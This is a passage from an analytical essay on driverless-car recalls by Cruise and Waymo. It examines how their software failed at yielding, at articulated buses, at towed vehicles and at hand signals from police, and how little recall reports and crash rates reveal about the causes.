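Cruise first disabled such left turns and reduced the area where its vehicles drove. In July it released an update that improved prediction, among other things, and it gradually brought the left turns back. Cruise judged that the new version would have taken a different path and avoided the crash. The company did not disclose whether the improvement came from more training data or a change in design.

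### Vehicles in two parts

In March 2023 a Cruise vehicle ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has a joint in the middle. The car's software detected both halves at first, as the bus was pulling out from a stop. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear half blocked the car's view of the front half, and then the bus slowed down.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software kept the hidden front half of an articulated bus in its model of the scene, assumed that it was still moving forward, and expected the rear half to follow. Normally, a hidden road user drops out of the list that a yielding rule applies to. Here, the software relied on the hidden front half even though the visible rear half was slowing directly ahead, and it braked too late.

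For the fault to cause a collision, the software had to detect both halves of the bus, the rear half then had to hide the front half, and the bus had to slow down close to the vehicle within the next few seconds. Buses, bus stops and braking are common in San Francisco, so this sequence can't have been very rare. Cruise traced the fault to a software release of 12 January, ten weeks before the collision, and had a new version in all 300 vehicles two days after the collision. The report does not describe what the new version changed. Two days is a short time to collect and train on many new recordings, so a specific correction seems more likely.

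Two Waymo vehicles hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other, in a situation closer to an unseen combination. WardsAuto reports Waymo's account, which accompanied a recall in February 2024. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards, at an angle across a traffic lane and a centre turn lane. After the first Waymo hit the pickup, the tow truck kept going, and the second Waymo hit the pickup again. Neither Waymo had a passenger.

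Waymo blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch". A vehicle normally travels roughly in the direction it faces, but a towed pickup can face the other way for its whole journey. A predictor that uses orientation to work out where the pickup is going will keep getting its direction wrong.

The tow truck and pickup count as an unseen combination because both are familiar vehicles and their arrangement was strange. But they were hooked together and moved as one object, so they could equally be called an unfamiliar kind of vehicle. The second collision adds little evidence to the first, because both Waymos faced almost the same scene and, if they ran the same software, would be expected to make the same mistake.

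### A signal that has to be remembered

The case most directly about yielding at intersections is Waymo's November 2026 recall of its vehicles because of how they responded to people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions, and then something briefly blocked the officer from view. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped.

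Consider a rule in the style of *LogiCity*: stop if some Y is an officer and Y is signalling you to stop. It gives the right answer while the officer is visible. When a lorry passes between them, no Y in view fits the rule, and the car is free to go. The rule needs a memory:

stop now = a stop signal now, or (stopped for a signal a moment ago and no release since)

With this version of the rule, the lorry makes no difference. The same form works for the school bus, where the car can go once the bus switches off its lights and pulls in its stop arm. The drawback is that if the officer walks away, or the car misses the wave that releases it, the car stays stopped until something else overrides the rule.

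Waymo's description fits a system that read the signal afresh at each moment, but other faults could produce the same behaviour. The company finished installing an update on 6 November, intended to improve responses to manual commands. It is not public whether the update added a memory of earlier signals, or what blocked the view. If a passing vehicle blocked it, the officer and the vehicle together caused a failure that the officer alone would not have caused.

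In this recall, as in many of the school bus cases, the vehicle yielded correctly at first but stopped yielding too early. Many of the tests described earlier could not have found this fault. The traffic rules in *LogiCity* depend only on the current step, and a question test covers only one moment.

### New rules, more data or fewer situations

Among these cases, the operator states a new rule only in the school bus recall. Cruise's left-turn update concerned prediction, and the published accounts of the articulated bus and the hand signals do not specify the type of change. None of the accounts describes the remedy as extra training data or a wider safety margin.

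Operators can also keep their vehicles out of the situation, as Cruise did when it avoided left turns for a month. Rivers reports that Waymo's vehicles had eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and three more on 9 November. Another Waymo vehicle tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company then halted freeway trips nationwide.

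The police roadblock looks like a good example of familiar vehicles in an unfamiliar formation, although Waymo's published explanation for the closed-lane recall, "unusual circumstances", doesn't identify a decision error. The company was still working on a remedy in late November. It had already recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in the summer over the risk of entering highway construction zones, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). As with the school buses, the problem continued after the first recall.

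### Incidents and crash rates

Operators seldom publish how many times their vehicles faced a given situation, so a list of failures usually can't show how often they happen. Cruise did publish this number for its left turns, reporting one incident of this type in more than 123,560 driverless turns. Because the estimate rests on a single event, the 95% interval for the true rate is wide, from about one in 4.9 million to one in 22,000.

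This figure counts only incidents like the one in June, so it is not a crash rate for left turns, and Cruise gives no comparable figure for human drivers. It is also weak evidence of how the software handled the unusual situation. If a car speeds straight on from a turning lane once in every 100,000 left turns, software that mishandled that situation every time would still have produced only about one such incident in 100,000 turns.

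Waymo publishes comparisons with human drivers. The American Bazaar reported in June 2026 that the company had driven more than 170 million miles autonomously and claimed a 13-fold reduction (about 92%) in crashes that cause serious injury or death. Rivers gives a more recent company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. Both figures cover the fleet's driving overall, not intersections specifically.

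The crash figures are still relevant because a city taxi crosses intersections all day in a changing mix of traffic. If Waymo's vehicles regularly drove into crossing traffic whenever the mix was new, a reduction of this size would be hard to explain. But serious crashes are a crude measure of yielding. The school bus fault caused no collisions, so it could have continued indefinitely without affecting the crash rate. Waymo pointed out to NHTSA that the sensors and collision avoidance kept working while its vehicles drove past the buses, which reduces the danger, but the vehicles were still breaking the rule.

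The 12 citations cover only cases that somebody noticed, penalised and linked to this fault, and the first known case led to no citation. The Austin school district documented 19 violations and public schools in Atlanta recorded six, but those counts are not limited to the same fault. Turning any of these counts into a rate would require knowing how many stopped school buses the fleet met. Before it decided on the recall, Waymo looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the filing doesn't include the figures.

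### What an outsider cannot establish

The three recall reports on the school buses, the left turn and the articulated bus describe what the software did wrong, but none mentions the data it was trained on. The standard form's field for the cause of the defect is empty in Waymo's school bus report and contains only the letters "NR" in the two Cruise reports, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023).

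Outsiders cannot tell whether a backwards pickup, or a speeding car in a turning lane, was absent from the training data. The school bus and articulated bus faults both appeared with a particular software release, and older versions had presumably handled the same scenes better, which is some evidence against a gap in the training data. A release can include a retrained network, so a gap is still possible, but a side effect of some other change is at least as plausible.

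The reports also don't separate learned parts from hand-written ones. Cruise's reflexive planner may have been a neural network, a set of rules or both. If engineers wrote the features that protect priority vehicles by hand, the school bus recall is evidence about how hand-written rules combine, and only indirectly about learned ones.

Recalls also start from failures. Nobody files a report when a driverless taxi waits correctly the first time it meets an ambulance and a police car together. Researchers cannot calculate a generalisation gap without data on those successes. An operator could identify the new scenes by comparing scene graphs from its training data with those from its driving logs, but outsiders have neither the data nor the logs.
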